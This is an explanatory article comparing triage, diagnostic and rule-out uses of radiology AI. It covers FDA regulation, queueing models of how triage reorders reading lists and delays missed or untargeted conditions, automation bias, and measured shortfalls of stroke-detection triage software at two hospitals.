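# Triage AI and diagnostic AI in medicine: why clinicians rely on them differently

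## Three uses of one algorithm: sorting, advising and ruling out

Software that analyses medical data, most often scans, can be used for triage, diagnosis or ruling out disease. Triage AI changes the order in which clinicians see cases, so that the urgent ones come first. Diagnostic AI gives the clinician an assessment of what a case may show. Rule-out AI classifies some cases as normal, so that they get fewer human readings than usual, or none. One algorithm can do all three jobs because each starts from the same estimate of whether a scan shows disease. The jobs differ in how much of the clinician's work the estimate replaces, and therefore in what happens to the patient when the estimate is wrong.

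Most practical experience with this software comes from radiology. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, and the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

### The reading list

Radiologists work through a reading list, a queue of scans waiting for interpretation. According to *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), a paper by FDA researchers, radiologists ordinarily read scans in order of arrival and break off only for an emergency, for instance when a physician asks for an immediate look at a particular patient. A scan with a brain haemorrhage that nobody suspects therefore waits behind routine scans that arrived earlier.

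Triage AI prioritises scans in that queue. The software analyses each non-emergency scan on arrival and gives a "yes" or a "no". It moves each "yes" scan up the list or flags it, and the radiologist reads it after any emergencies but before all the "no" scans. The first product of this type that the FDA authorised, in 2018, checked for large vessel occlusion, a blockage in a major artery of the brain that causes severe strokes.

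Diagnostic AI shows its output while the clinician is interpreting the scan, and it can leave the order of the queue unchanged. The output may be a box around a spot on the lung, a score for how likely a lump is to be malignant, or the name of a disease. One recent product, Qure.ai's qXR-Detect, draws boxes around suspicious regions on chest X-rays and has been cleared by the FDA for six new indications (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

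Rule-out AI shortens the queue. The FDA's 2022 guidance on detection software gives the example of a program that identifies normal MRI scans, which then need no review by a clinician. In breast screening programmes where two radiologists read every mammogram, a milder version can replace one of the two readings when the software finds the mammogram normal. The FDA guidance confusingly calls rule-out software "computer-triage", although it lists triage and notification software separately. The regulation on triage and notification software describes devices that leave every case in the queue.

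### A thousand scans

Two numbers describe how accurate such software is. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it leaves unflagged. Prevalence, which describes the patient group, is the share of cases in that group that have the disease.

Suppose 1,000 non-emergency scans arrive and 100 of them show the disease, a prevalence of 10%. The software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%. (Thompson and colleagues use these values to illustrate their model, not to describe a particular product.) The software flags 95 of the 100 diseased scans and misses 5, the false negatives. Of the 900 healthy scans, it correctly does not flag 801 and wrongly flags 99, the false positives.

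| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 99 | 194 |
| Unflagged | 5 | 801 | 806 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

With π for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the share of scans that the software flags is

π · Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp) = 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.11 = 0.194.

The software catches 95% of the disease, but only about half of its flags are correct (95 of 194, top row). The healthy group is nine times as large as the diseased one, so even a modest error rate among healthy people produces about as many false flags as there are true cases. Of the 806 scans the software does not flag, 801 (99.4%) are from people without the disease.

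Both figures depend on prevalence. If the same software is used in a group in which 1% have the disease, about one flag in twelve is correct, and fewer than one in a thousand unflagged scans comes from a patient with the disease. To judge how far to trust a flag, clinicians therefore need to know how common the disease is among the patients being scanned, as well as the sensitivity and specificity on the label.

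The 5 missed cases are where the uses part ways:

- With triage AI, a radiologist still reads the 5, but later, because flagged scans have overtaken them (how much later depends on how busy the department is).
- With diagnostic AI, a radiologist reads the 5 at the usual time, but with a clean result from the software that may reassure them into looking less hard.
- With rule-out AI, in its full form, nobody reads the 5.

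The 99 false alarms have different consequences in each use. In triage, each one moves a healthy person's scan ahead of other people's. In diagnostic use, a false alarm can send a healthy person for another scan or a biopsy. In rule-out use, it does little harm, since the radiologist reads a scan they would have read anyway and the software just saves less labour. A hospital that wants to rule cases out therefore has good reason to tolerate more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. Algorithms of this kind usually compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so lowering the threshold makes that exchange. The same algorithm may therefore run at different settings for different jobs.

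The table describes the software working alone, so it is not a count of harmed patients. Radiologists miss things without any software, and they will catch some of the 5 that the software missed. Except under full rule-out, patients get the software together with a person, and the result depends on what that person does with the output.

### Reliance and automation bias

Reliance here means letting the software's output replace some of one's own checking. Two radiologists might use the same triage product on the same 1,000 scans and rely on it differently. Both read the 194 flagged scans first, so the reading list alone would not show the difference. One then reads the other 806 as carefully as ever, while the other skims them, assuming the software has already checked them. The first radiologist relies on the software only for the order of work, while the second has started to use it as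 a rule-out device, although it was installed only for triage.

Relying on the software is not a mistake in itself. A clinician who rechecked everything as if the software did not exist would gain nothing from it, except perhaps a second opinion. And because 801 of the 806 unflagged scans are healthy, a radiologist who skims them will be right nearly every time.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite other evidence against it. It takes two forms. A clinician may act on a false alarm, recalling one of the 99 healthy patients although the image looks clean. Or a clinician may pass one of the 5 diseased scans the software missed, although they would have caught it unaided. A clinician who misses a tumour while using the software isn't necessarily showing automation bias, since they might have missed it anyway. To tell whether automation bias is the cause, researchers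 have to compare readers who use the software with readers who don't.

### Four device classes and the evidence behind each

US regulation treats sorting and advising software separately. Part 892 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines four types of radiology software. All four are in the FDA's middle tier of risk (class II), but each has its own list of things the manufacturer must demonstrate.

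Triage AI comes under section 892.2080, "radiological computer aided triage and notification software". The FDA created the class with an order of February 13, 2018, and codified it two years later (FDA, 2020). Such a device notifies designated clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is ready for review. It may not mark or highlight a location in the image, so a radiologist who gets a flag still has to find the abnormality without a pointer to it. It also may not remove cases from the reading queue, and it runs in parallel with the standard of care, which "remains the default option for all cases". According to the FDA's product-code page, the software gives no information from the image analysis beyond the triage and notification. In November 2026 the agency cleared one such product, a2z-Omni-Triage, for nine findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, including bowel perforation (Hall,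 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*).

Diagnostic AI is spread over the other three:

- Section 892.2070 covers detection. The software marks parts of an image that may be abnormal, such as a possible lung nodule or a decayed tooth. The text excludes using it for triage or to recommend a diagnosis.
- Section 892.2060 covers diagnosis, in the narrow sense of characterising lesions that may be cancer. The first product was QuantX, in July 2017, which gives a score for a lesion on breast MRI, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.
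- Section 892.2090 covers software that does both, and extends to fractures and other findings besides cancer.

Rule-out AI fits none of the four classes. Software in the triage class keeps every case in the queue, software in the two detection classes does not replace a clinician's review, and software in the diagnosis class leaves diagnostic decisions to the clinical user. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA recommended that developers of rule-out software ask the agency what route to market and what evidence would apply.

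The evidence requirements follow the same division. For triage software, the manufacturer must report how the algorithm performs alone and show that it provides "effective triage", which the regulation illustrates with a shorter time until the chosen clinicians review the prioritised images. The evidence gathered in practice appears somewhat thinner. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter of the same guide, says that current evaluations consist mainly of stand-alone tests of sensitivity, specificity, the area under the curve (a single figure for how well the scores separate diseased from healthy cases across all thresholds) and time to notification. Time to notification shows the FDA how quickly the software sends an alert, but a test without clinicians cannot show whether anyone opens the scan sooner.

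Manufacturers of detection and diagnosis software must show how the software performs on its own and that it improves its readers' performance. The usual method for showing improvement is a multi-reader, multi-case study. Regulators often expect a fully crossed design, in which every reader interprets every case with and without the software, so that differences in skill between readers are not mistaken for an effect of the software. Section 892.2090 also requires that the readers match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience. The test cases must represent the typical patient population, with extra cases added only where an important subgroup would otherwise be too small. The regulation does not name the multi-reader, multi-case design. The American College of Radiology (ACR), citing a manufacturer's petition, reports that the FDA commonly recommends such studies,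 although the wording allows alternatives.

This difference in evidence matters for reliance. If a detection product made readers careless enough to do worse overall, a reader study should detect it, at least in test conditions. A stand-alone test of a triage product involves no readers, so it cannot reveal even severe automation bias. Testing without readers is defensible as long as the flag affects only the order of reading. RAPS advises manufacturers to repeat in their submissions that triage devices are only for flagging and prioritising patients, and a clearance on those terms gives a clinician no evidence for treating the flag as a finding.

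### Proposals and rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The four classes have changed little in two years. In June 2025 the FDA added section 892.2090 to the Code of Federal Regulations, but the classification had applied since May 2018, as PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* notes, so manufacturers did not face a new category.

The serious challenge was a petition from Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company. To get clearance, a manufacturer normally files a premarket notification, or 510(k), showing that its new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Harrison.ai asked the FDA to waive this step for all four classes when the manufacturer already held a clearance, subject to certain conditions, and to rely more on the manufacturer's own plan for monitoring the product after launch. The government had made a similar proposal in January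 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, to drop the review of a broad range of imaging software. The next administration abandoned that plan, as AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reported.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, Harrison.ai submitted its request on October 22, 2025, and the FDA published it on December 29 and refused it on April 1, 2026. Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that it would go well beyond small updates and let entirely new products into clinical use without review.

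Two of the FDA's reasons, as Carey reports them, bear on how far anyone should trust these tools. The agency looked at several years of clearances under one product code and found that it had put every one of those applications on hold at some point, in each case partly over test methods or results. The applicants had often won clearance before, so a good earlier product was weak evidence about the next one. The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists, because they look at the images themselves, readily notice when a software change affects safety. The truth about an individual patient may not be known until after the software's output has contributed to a misdiagnosis, and a physician often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one on a screening mammogram without a biopsy. This argument applies to both triage and diagnosis, and it is a reason to doubt that a clinician's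 day-to-day impression of a product can replace formal testing.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support, software that offers recommendations to clinicians and in some cases is not regulated as a device. The revision removed a discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, which had both been factors in judging whether a program merely supports a clinician, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). Radiology gained no exemption, since software that analyses medical images remains a device, as Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* explains. Tools that work from ordinary clinical records, such as a patient's symptoms and single vital-sign readings, have more latitude than before. It is unclear how much more, because companies should still expect oversight if their software issues time-critical directives,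 according to the second article.

In June 2026 the agency also added a class for software that takes measurements from images and comes with a pre-agreed plan for later modifications (Federal Register, *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software*, 2026). Measuring how far an artery has narrowed counts as quantitative imaging. If the software also gave the probability of a heart attack based on that narrowing, it would probably no longer fit that category.

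The newest proposal, which the FDA raised for discussion in a paper of August 18, 2026, is to grade the risk of devices that use generative AI (models that produce text or images) by clinical significance and autonomy. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. If the FDA adopted the autonomy criterion, rule-out software built on such models would rate high on it, and triage software would rate low because a clinician still reads every scan.

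## The view that triage needs little trust because every case is still read

Regulators and manufacturers can defend triage AI without claiming that it is especially accurate, because the software only reorders the reading list. A miss delays the reading of that scan and a false alarm pushes another patient's scan back, but a radiologist still decides what each scan shows. On this view, a radiologist needs only a little trust in a flag, about as much as in a colleague who says "look at this one first", because reading the scan will show whether the flag was right.

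The FDA's rules for the triage class fit this argument, and so does the way the agency's researchers evaluate the devices. *Evaluation of Computed-Aided Triage (CADt) Devices Using Queueing Theory*, by Thompson, Samuelson and colleagues, measures how many minutes the software takes off the wait of diseased patients it flags and adds to the wait of those it misses. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to describe the devices the same way, because their clearances cover only triage. The description is also common outside the agency. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, presents these tools as a way of moving suspected emergencies up the worklist.

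But "only time" could mean five minutes or five hours, so the argument depends on how long the delays are. The FDA researchers' queueing model can be used to calculate them.

### How long each scan waits

The simplest version of the model, which Thompson and colleagues set out in 2023, has one radiologist and no emergencies. Scans arrive at random, and reading times vary at random around an average s that is the same for diseased and healthy scans. When a flagged scan arrives, the radiologist stops reading any unflagged scan, reads the flagged one, and then resumes where they left off.

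The length of the queue depends mostly on the load, r, which is the share of the radiologist's time that incoming scans fill. At r = 0.8, the scans that arrive in an average hour take 48 minutes to read. The radiologist keeps up on average, but a queue forms because scans arrive in bunches.

Take the department without AI first. In a queue of this type, the chance of finding exactly n scans in the department (counting the one on the screen) is rⁿ(1 − r), and the average number is r/(1 − r). At r = 0.8 that is four scans. A new arrival therefore has four scans ahead of it on average, and at ten minutes each it waits 40 minutes. The general formula comes from Little's law, which states that the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. Scans arrive at a rate of r/s, so each spends s/(1 − r) in the department. Subtracting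 the reading time s leaves the wait:

wait without AI = rs / (1 − r)

Flagged scans never wait behind unflagged ones. They form a queue of their own with a smaller load, f, which is the share of the radiologist's time that flagged scans fill. The same formula applies with f in place of r:

wait if flagged = fs / (1 − f)

For the unflagged scans, the useful fact is that sorting neither creates work nor removes it. The department still holds r/(1 − r) scans on average, of which f/(1 − f) are flagged. That leaves (r − f)/((1 − f)(1 − r)) unflagged scans. Dividing by the rate at which unflagged scans arrive, (r − f)/s, and subtracting the reading time again gives:

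wait if unflagged = s / ((1 − f)(1 − r)) − s

In the example of 1,000 scans, the software flags 19.4% of them, so at r = 0.8 the flagged load is 0.8 × 0.194 = 0.155. With s at 10 minutes, a flagged scan waits 1.8 minutes and an unflagged scan 49.2. Of the 100 diseased scans, 95 get the short wait and 5 get the long one:

0.95 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 49.2 = 4.2 minutes

With the software, the average scan showing disease waits about 4 minutes instead of 40. The 5 that the software missed each wait about 9 minutes longer than they would have without it. The average over all 1,000 scans is still 40 minutes, because the scans of healthy patients now wait 44.

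The same calculation at other loads, with all waits in minutes:

| Load (r) | Without AI | Flagged | Unflagged, including missed cases | Average for diseased cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 1.8 | 49.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 2.3 | 235.2 | 13.9 |

*Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the work, gives a larger saving in its text, "about an hour" at a load of 0.8. That cannot be right for these inputs, since the average scan waits only 40 minutes without triage. A figure caption in the same paper gives roughly 36 minutes, which agrees with the calculation here (40 − 4.2). Saving an hour would take a load of about 0.87.

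### Why modest accuracy is enough

Since the average wait is fixed, sorting can only shift waiting time from some scans to others. Diseased patients as a group wait less whenever the software does better than chance, meaning that it flags their scans more often than scans in general. In the same department, an algorithm with a sensitivity of only 50% and a specificity of 80% would cut the average wait for a diseased scan from 40 minutes to 27. No hospital would let such an algorithm dismiss scans on its own, and few radiologists would want its opinion on a diagnosis, but it would still be of some use for sorting.

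This is the best argument for the low-trust view, and real products easily meet the threshold. The 95% and 89% in the example are averages that Thompson and colleagues took from the FDA's clearance summaries for 82 triage devices.

False alarms can further delay patients whose disease the software missed. Each of the 194 flagged scans is read about 38 minutes sooner, a total of roughly 7,400 minutes, and each of the 806 unflagged scans waits about 9 minutes longer as a result. More than half of the saved minutes go to the 99 healthy people whom the software flagged by mistake. If it made no false alarms, a missed case would wait 4 minutes longer than without AI, not 9.

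Lowering the threshold to catch more disease also helps only up to a point. If the software flags every case or none, the radiologist is back to reading in order of arrival, and the software saves no time. The best setting lies between these extremes, and it is not necessarily the one with the fewest misses.

### When the delay grows

The extra wait for an unflagged scan equals the wait for a flagged one divided by 1 − r, where r is the load. As the load rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the flagged wait hardly changes (1.8 to 2.3 minutes), but 1 − r shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05. The extra wait for a missed case therefore rises from about 9 minutes to about 45, though it stays between a fifth and a quarter of the wait the patient would have had anyway.

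Thompson and colleagues conclude that triage software is most effective in busy, short-staffed departments. The formulas support this, but they also show that a miss causes the longest delay in those departments. In a quiet department, the software saves the average diseased patient only about three minutes, and a miss adds a delay of less than one minute.

Whether a delay of 9 or 45 minutes matters depends on the disease. For large vessel occlusion, the researchers extrapolate linearly from a meta-analysis in which every 15 minutes of earlier treatment left 3.9% of stroke patients with less disability. By that estimate, the average saving of 36 minutes would leave about 9 in 100 stroke patients less disabled. Among patients whose stroke the software missed, about 2 in 100 would lose that benefit with an extra 9 minutes, and about 12 in 100 with an extra 45. This assumes that every minute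 saved or lost in reading is also saved or lost in treatment, which overstates both the software's benefit and the harm from missed cases. Even so, the trade looks favourable for stroke patients as a group, because 95 gain for every 5 who lose, though in an overloaded department the loss to those 5 would be hard to call negligible.

The model also assumes that radiologists stop reading their current scan as soon as another is flagged. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that some prefer to finish first, but they keep the assumption because evaluations of triage devices also make it and because it gives the software's best-case result. If the radiologist finishes first, a flagged scan in the example waits 9.5 minutes instead of 1.8, and the average diseased scan waits 11.4 minutes. The saving falls from 36 minutes to 29. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage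 Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same FDA group, reports the same proportion, with interruption making the changes in waiting time about 1.25 times as large at this load.

Other simplifications matter less. When Thompson and colleagues added emergencies that override the software's order, the time saved hardly changed, even when emergencies made up half of all images, because they delay the sorted and unsorted lists about equally. Adding a second radiologist reduces the saving because the queue is already shorter. The saving grows if healthy scans take longer to read than diseased ones, because a diseased scan then saves more time by moving ahead of them.

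The researchers checked the theory against a simulation that put each imaginary scan into two departments, one with the software and one without, and the results matched. That confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how real departments behave. Measured time savings vary a good deal. Radiology Business' *AI triage software significantly reduces radiology report turnaround times, with a caveat* reports that turnaround time for one product fell by about 22 minutes in working hours and under 3 minutes off-hours.

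The argument depends most on the model's assumption that the software affects only how soon a radiologist opens a scan, so an unflagged scan gets as much reading time as it would have without the software. The model no longer describes a radiologist who treats a flag as a finding, or the absence of one as a clean result.

### Urgent conditions that no device looks for

In the 1,000-scan example, "healthy" only means free of the one disease the software targets. Some of the 801 scans it correctly leaves unflagged may show something else just as urgent, and they move back in the queue with the rest. A device's sensitivity does not reflect these delays, because the software has made no error about these patients.

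Mastrianni and colleagues built their model to count them. The FDA has cleared more than 87 triage devices, most of which look for a single condition, and some hospitals now run several at once. The paper's main example is a list of brain scans that one radiologist reads. It contains three urgent conditions:

- Large vessel occlusion, in 12.5% of the CT angiograms (CT scans with a dye that shows the blood vessels). One device looks for it.
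- Subdural haemorrhage, bleeding under the brain's tough outer covering, in 21% of the plain CT scans. A second device looks for it.
- Subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain, in 5.3% of the plain CT scans. No device looks for it.

The researchers assumed that angiograms make up 30% of the list and plain CTs 70%, because they found no published figures for the split. They gave each device the average accuracy of 12 cleared products, which came to 92% sensitivity and 91% specificity for the stroke device and 94% and 93% for the haemorrhage device. Reading a scan takes 30 minutes on average.

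With both devices running, patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage wait markedly longer than they would with no AI. The paper plots the size of the delay on a graph, but its inputs also fit the formulas above. At a load of 0.8, with the radiologist interrupting for flags, every condition waits 120 minutes on average without AI. With the two devices, the averages are:

| Condition | Device? | Average wait (minutes) | Change (minutes) |
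|---|---|---|---|
| Large vessel occlusion | yes | 18 | 102 sooner |
| Subdural haemorrhage | yes | 16 | 104 sooner |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | no | 144 | 24 later |

With the same inputs, 1,000 scans would include about 12 occlusions and subdural haemorrhages that the devices missed, and about 35 subarachnoid haemorrhages that neither device flagged. Roughly three-quarters of the urgent scans left at the back of the list would therefore be there because no device for subarachnoid haemorrhage was installed. A risk estimate based only on the two sensitivity figures would leave out these 35 cases.

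The example probably overstates the danger for subarachnoid haemorrhage. The clearance documents did not break down accuracy by type of bleed, so Mastrianni and colleagues took the figures for their subdural device from products that detect haemorrhage inside the skull in general. Those products would presumably flag many subarachnoid haemorrhages too. It is safer to treat subarachnoid haemorrhage here as a stand-in for any urgent condition that has no device.

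Adding another device helps the patients it targets but can lengthen the wait for others. With only the stroke device, patients with subdural haemorrhage wait longer. Adding the haemorrhage device means they are seen much sooner than they would be with no device, and it adds little delay for stroke patients. For subarachnoid haemorrhage, however, the formulas give a delay of about 7 minutes with the stroke device alone and 24 minutes with both. Ranking suspected strokes ahead of suspected bleeds slightly helps stroke patients but doesn't help those with subarachnoid haemorrhage, who come last either way.

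In the version with the stroke device alone, stroke patients save the most time when the software wrongly flags about 20% of the angiograms without an occlusion. At that threshold, patients with subdural haemorrhage wait up to about 15 minutes longer. If the hospital lowers the threshold further, stroke patients save less time and the delay for the others rises to about 50 minutes.

False alarms can also happen to help patients with a condition that no device targets. The haemorrhage device analyses every plain CT, including those with subarachnoid bleeding, and flags a few of those by mistake. At a low enough threshold, it flags so many of them that they are read sooner than they would be without AI. A larger test with nine conditions and four devices found a similar benefit for one condition that had no device. A hospital could hardly plan around this effect, but it shows that the delay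 depends on which scans the devices process as well as on what they are designed to detect.

No one has yet confirmed the multi-device model in a working hospital. Researchers would need to know every condition on a reading list and when each scan arrived and was opened, which Mastrianni and colleagues describe as very hard data to collect. The earlier single-device model has passed a check against clinical data. Moving some scans forward has to move others back, so the direction of the effect is not really in doubt, but the figures in minutes are estimates for a hypothetical department.

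This is a bigger problem for the low-trust view than ordinary misses are. A radiologist still reads the scan showing the subarachnoid haemorrhage, but whether the delay is tolerable depends on what else is in the queue, which no accuracy figure for the device measures.

### The longest waits, and a cap on them

Averages also don't show how long the worst-off patients wait. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) examined both the average and the longest turnaround time (the time until a report is ready). They used 1,408 examinations at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf to measure how quickly X-rays arrived and how quickly radiologists reported them, and another 600 to estimate how common each finding was. They then simulated about a million chest X-rays over 11,000 days. The software looked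 for eight findings and ranked them by urgency, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at the top.

The researchers also tried a cap on waiting. Once an X-ray has waited longer than a set limit, it moves to the front of the list, whatever the software made of it. The table gives their results in minutes, along with those for imaginary software that never makes a mistake:

| Reading order | Pneumothorax: average | Pneumothorax: longest | Normal X-ray: average | Normal X-ray: longest |
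|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
| AI | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| AI with a cap | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
| Perfect AI | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

Sorting more than halved the average turnaround for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), but the longest turnaround rose from about 15 hours to almost 20. The patient who waited longest was probably one whose collapsed lung the software missed on a day when it flagged many other X-rays. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the average fell by a third, but the longest turnaround rose from about 15.5 hours to nearly 36.

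To get the shortest average turnaround for pneumothorax, Baltruschat and colleagues chose a setting at which the software raised few false alarms (5%) but missed 18% of the pneumothoraces. That miss rate would be poor for a diagnostic tool. They also tried a more cautious setting, which missed only 5% but raised false alarms on 20% of the X-rays without a pneumothorax. The average turnaround was slightly longer, at 36.7 minutes, and the longest did not improve either (1,293 minutes). With a lower miss rate, fewer patients face a long delay, but those still missed wait behind more flagged X-rays.

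A cap deals with the problem more directly because it works even when no one knows which cases the software got wrong. In the simulation, it cut the longest turnaround for pneumothorax by 199 minutes and added only about 3 minutes to the average, which seems a very good trade-off. For pleural effusion, it cut the longest turnaround from 2,144 minutes to 1,357.

Baltruschat and colleagues go further and write that the cap solves the problem of missed cases and returns the longest turnaround for pneumothorax to the current standard. Their figures don't quite support this. With the cap, the longest turnaround was still 10% higher for pneumothorax than when X-rays were read in order of arrival, and 46% higher for pleural effusion. The 89-minute difference for pneumothorax could be partly chance, though, because a maximum depends on a single X-ray. Five of the eight findings share the same longest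 turnaround under the cap, 1,357 minutes, quite possibly because one X-ray showed all five.

A hospital also cannot eliminate long waits by repeatedly shortening the cap on waiting time. If the cap is too short, nearly every X-ray reaches it and moves to the front, so the radiologist is reading in order of arrival again.

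## The view that a triage flag becomes a diagnosis in use

On this view, clinicians can't take a flag only as an instruction about the order of reading, as in the queueing model, because it is also evidence about the patient. People under time pressure will use the evidence they have, regardless of the "triage" label.

### How much a flag reveals

In the example of 1,000 scans, a flag raises a patient's chance of disease from 10% to 49%, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.6%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same figures. It works on odds, here the ratio of diseased to healthy patients:

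odds with a flag = (100/900) × Se / (1 − Sp) = 0.111 × 0.95 / 0.11 = 0.96, or 49%

odds without a flag = (100/900) × (1 − Se) / Sp = 0.111 × 0.05 / 0.89 = 0.006, or 0.6%

A flag multiplies the odds of disease by almost 9, and its absence divides them by about 18. Neither number depends on whether the manufacturer sells the software for triage or for diagnosis.

The shift matters most when the image is ambiguous. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as common in diseased scans as in healthy ones. Without the software, the shadow means a 25% chance of disease. On a flagged scan it means 74%, and on an unflagged scan about 2%. A radiologist who reasoned perfectly would therefore report identical shadows differently depending on the flag. (The calculation treats the shadow and the flag as independent evidence. Both come from the same image, so the real gap is probably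 narrower.)

Hospital figures show similar shifts. In *Diagnostic accuracy of a decision support software*, Brainomix's stroke software e-CTA analysed 300 CT angiograms. It found 18 of 21 large vessel occlusions and raised 34 false alarms. In *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images*, Seyam, Weikert and colleagues (2022) studied the use of Aidoc's haemorrhage detector on 3,017 emergency head scans at a university hospital.

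| Share of scans with the disease | All | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of 1,000 scans | 10% | 49% | 0.6% |
| Stroke software, 300 scans | 7% | 35% | 1.2% |
| Haemorrhage software, 3,017 scans | 14% | 71% | 2.2% |

Radiologists may not adjust their judgement this much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions in an experiment and found that the radiologists put too little weight on the predictions. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own impressions, the same simplification as in the shadow example. The predictions were diagnostic aids, so the result is only indirect evidence about triage flags, but it counts against the idea that clinicians simply adopt the software's output.

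### Stroke alerts that reach the specialist first

Alerts for large vessel occlusion often go to someone other than a radiologist. Ordinarily a radiologist reads the CT angiogram and then notifies a neurovascular specialist. Viz.ai's software, which the FDA authorised in 2018, texts the specialist while the radiologist is still reading the images. The FDA saw this earlier notice as the benefit, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Viz.ai's stroke detection software*, but added that the specialist must still review the images on a clinical workstation. *How to Improve the Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke by Modern Technologies* reports that at one hospital the software took 5 minutes on average to process a scan, while the usual notification took 32. A specialist could therefore have the alert for about 27 minutes before getting a radiologist's opinion.

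The specialist can also preview compressed images on a phone. Under the terms of an October 2022 clearance, reproduced in Innolitics (2022), these previews are for information only and not for diagnostic use beyond notification.

Medicare's 2020 decision to pay for triage software encouraged hospitals to adopt it, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review*. Fierce Biotech reported that more than 1,000 hospitals had Viz.ai's platform by April 2022.

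That month the FDA sent health care providers a letter about the whole group of stroke products, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). The agency said that information from real-world use suggested providers might not know what the devices were for, and that using them for anything else could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. It recommended that providers never let a flag replace an imaging physician's interpretation, remember that an unflagged scan may still show an occlusion, and find out which arteries their product was designed and tested to assess, since some products don't cover them all. The other two recommendations repeated the case for using the software for triage.

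The FDA's letter gave no count of misuse and described no injured patient, so it is stronger evidence of the agency's concern than of how often the problem occurs. On July 26, 2023, the agency added a reference to a new study of how two of the products performed in practice, but left its recommendations unchanged.

### What the software missed at two stroke centres

That study, *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification* (Kunst et al., 2023), examined consecutive "code stroke" angiograms, which hospitals take when they suspect an acute stroke, from two hospitals that used different products. It compared the software's results with the original radiology reports, artery by artery. The internal carotid artery carries blood up the neck into the brain. M1 is the first segment of its largest branch, the middle cerebral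 artery, and the smaller segments after M1 divides are called M2.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 704 | 642 |
| Scans with no result from the software | 79 | 20 |
| Manufacturer's sensitivity and specificity | 97% and 95.6% | 87.8% and 89.6% |
| Measured in the internal carotid and M1 | 85.3% and 91.9% | 90.7% and 97.9% |
| Sensitivity with M2 included | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Sensitivity for all proximal vessels | 59.9% | 59.4% |

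In the largest arteries, one product performed worse than its manufacturer's figures and the other performed better. When the researchers counted occlusions in all the proximal vessels, both products missed about four in ten. This would have been hard to foresee from the instructions. Those for the product at hospital A named the middle cerebral artery, which includes M2, and those for the product at hospital B did not specify any segments. Viz.ai's October 2022 clearance is clearer because it limits the analysis to M1 and the end of the internal carotid.

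The gap between the manufacturer's figures and the measured ones matters little to someone who uses the software only to order a list, but it matters a great deal to someone who takes the absence of a flag as reassurance. Suppose 10% of the patients at hospital A have an occlusion in the carotid or M1. About 1 in 290 unflagged scans would show an occlusion by the manufacturer's figures, and 1 in 57 by the measured figures. If the 10% instead refers to occlusions in any proximal vessel, and specificity stays the same, it would be about 1 in 22.

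At hospital A, the software also returned no result for 11% of the scans. Unless the software reports the failure, a specialist waiting for an alert cannot tell those patients from patients with a negative result.

Kunst and colleagues tested only the software, so their figures show how unreliable these products would be as diagnostic tests but not whether anyone used them that way. The comparison with radiology reports also misses some errors, because a scan counts as healthy if the radiologist overlooked an occlusion.

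### Acting on an alert before anyone reads the scan

A specialist who responds to an alert before the radiologist has reported on the scan may mistake the alert for a finding. The ACR (2023) raised this concern when it described the study by Kunst and colleagues. Manufacturers commonly send results straight to phones, which can bypass the radiologist who would have checked them. The display includes little or no warning that the result is for triage only. The ACR considered the danger greatest where no expert radiologist is available to interpret the scan in real time.

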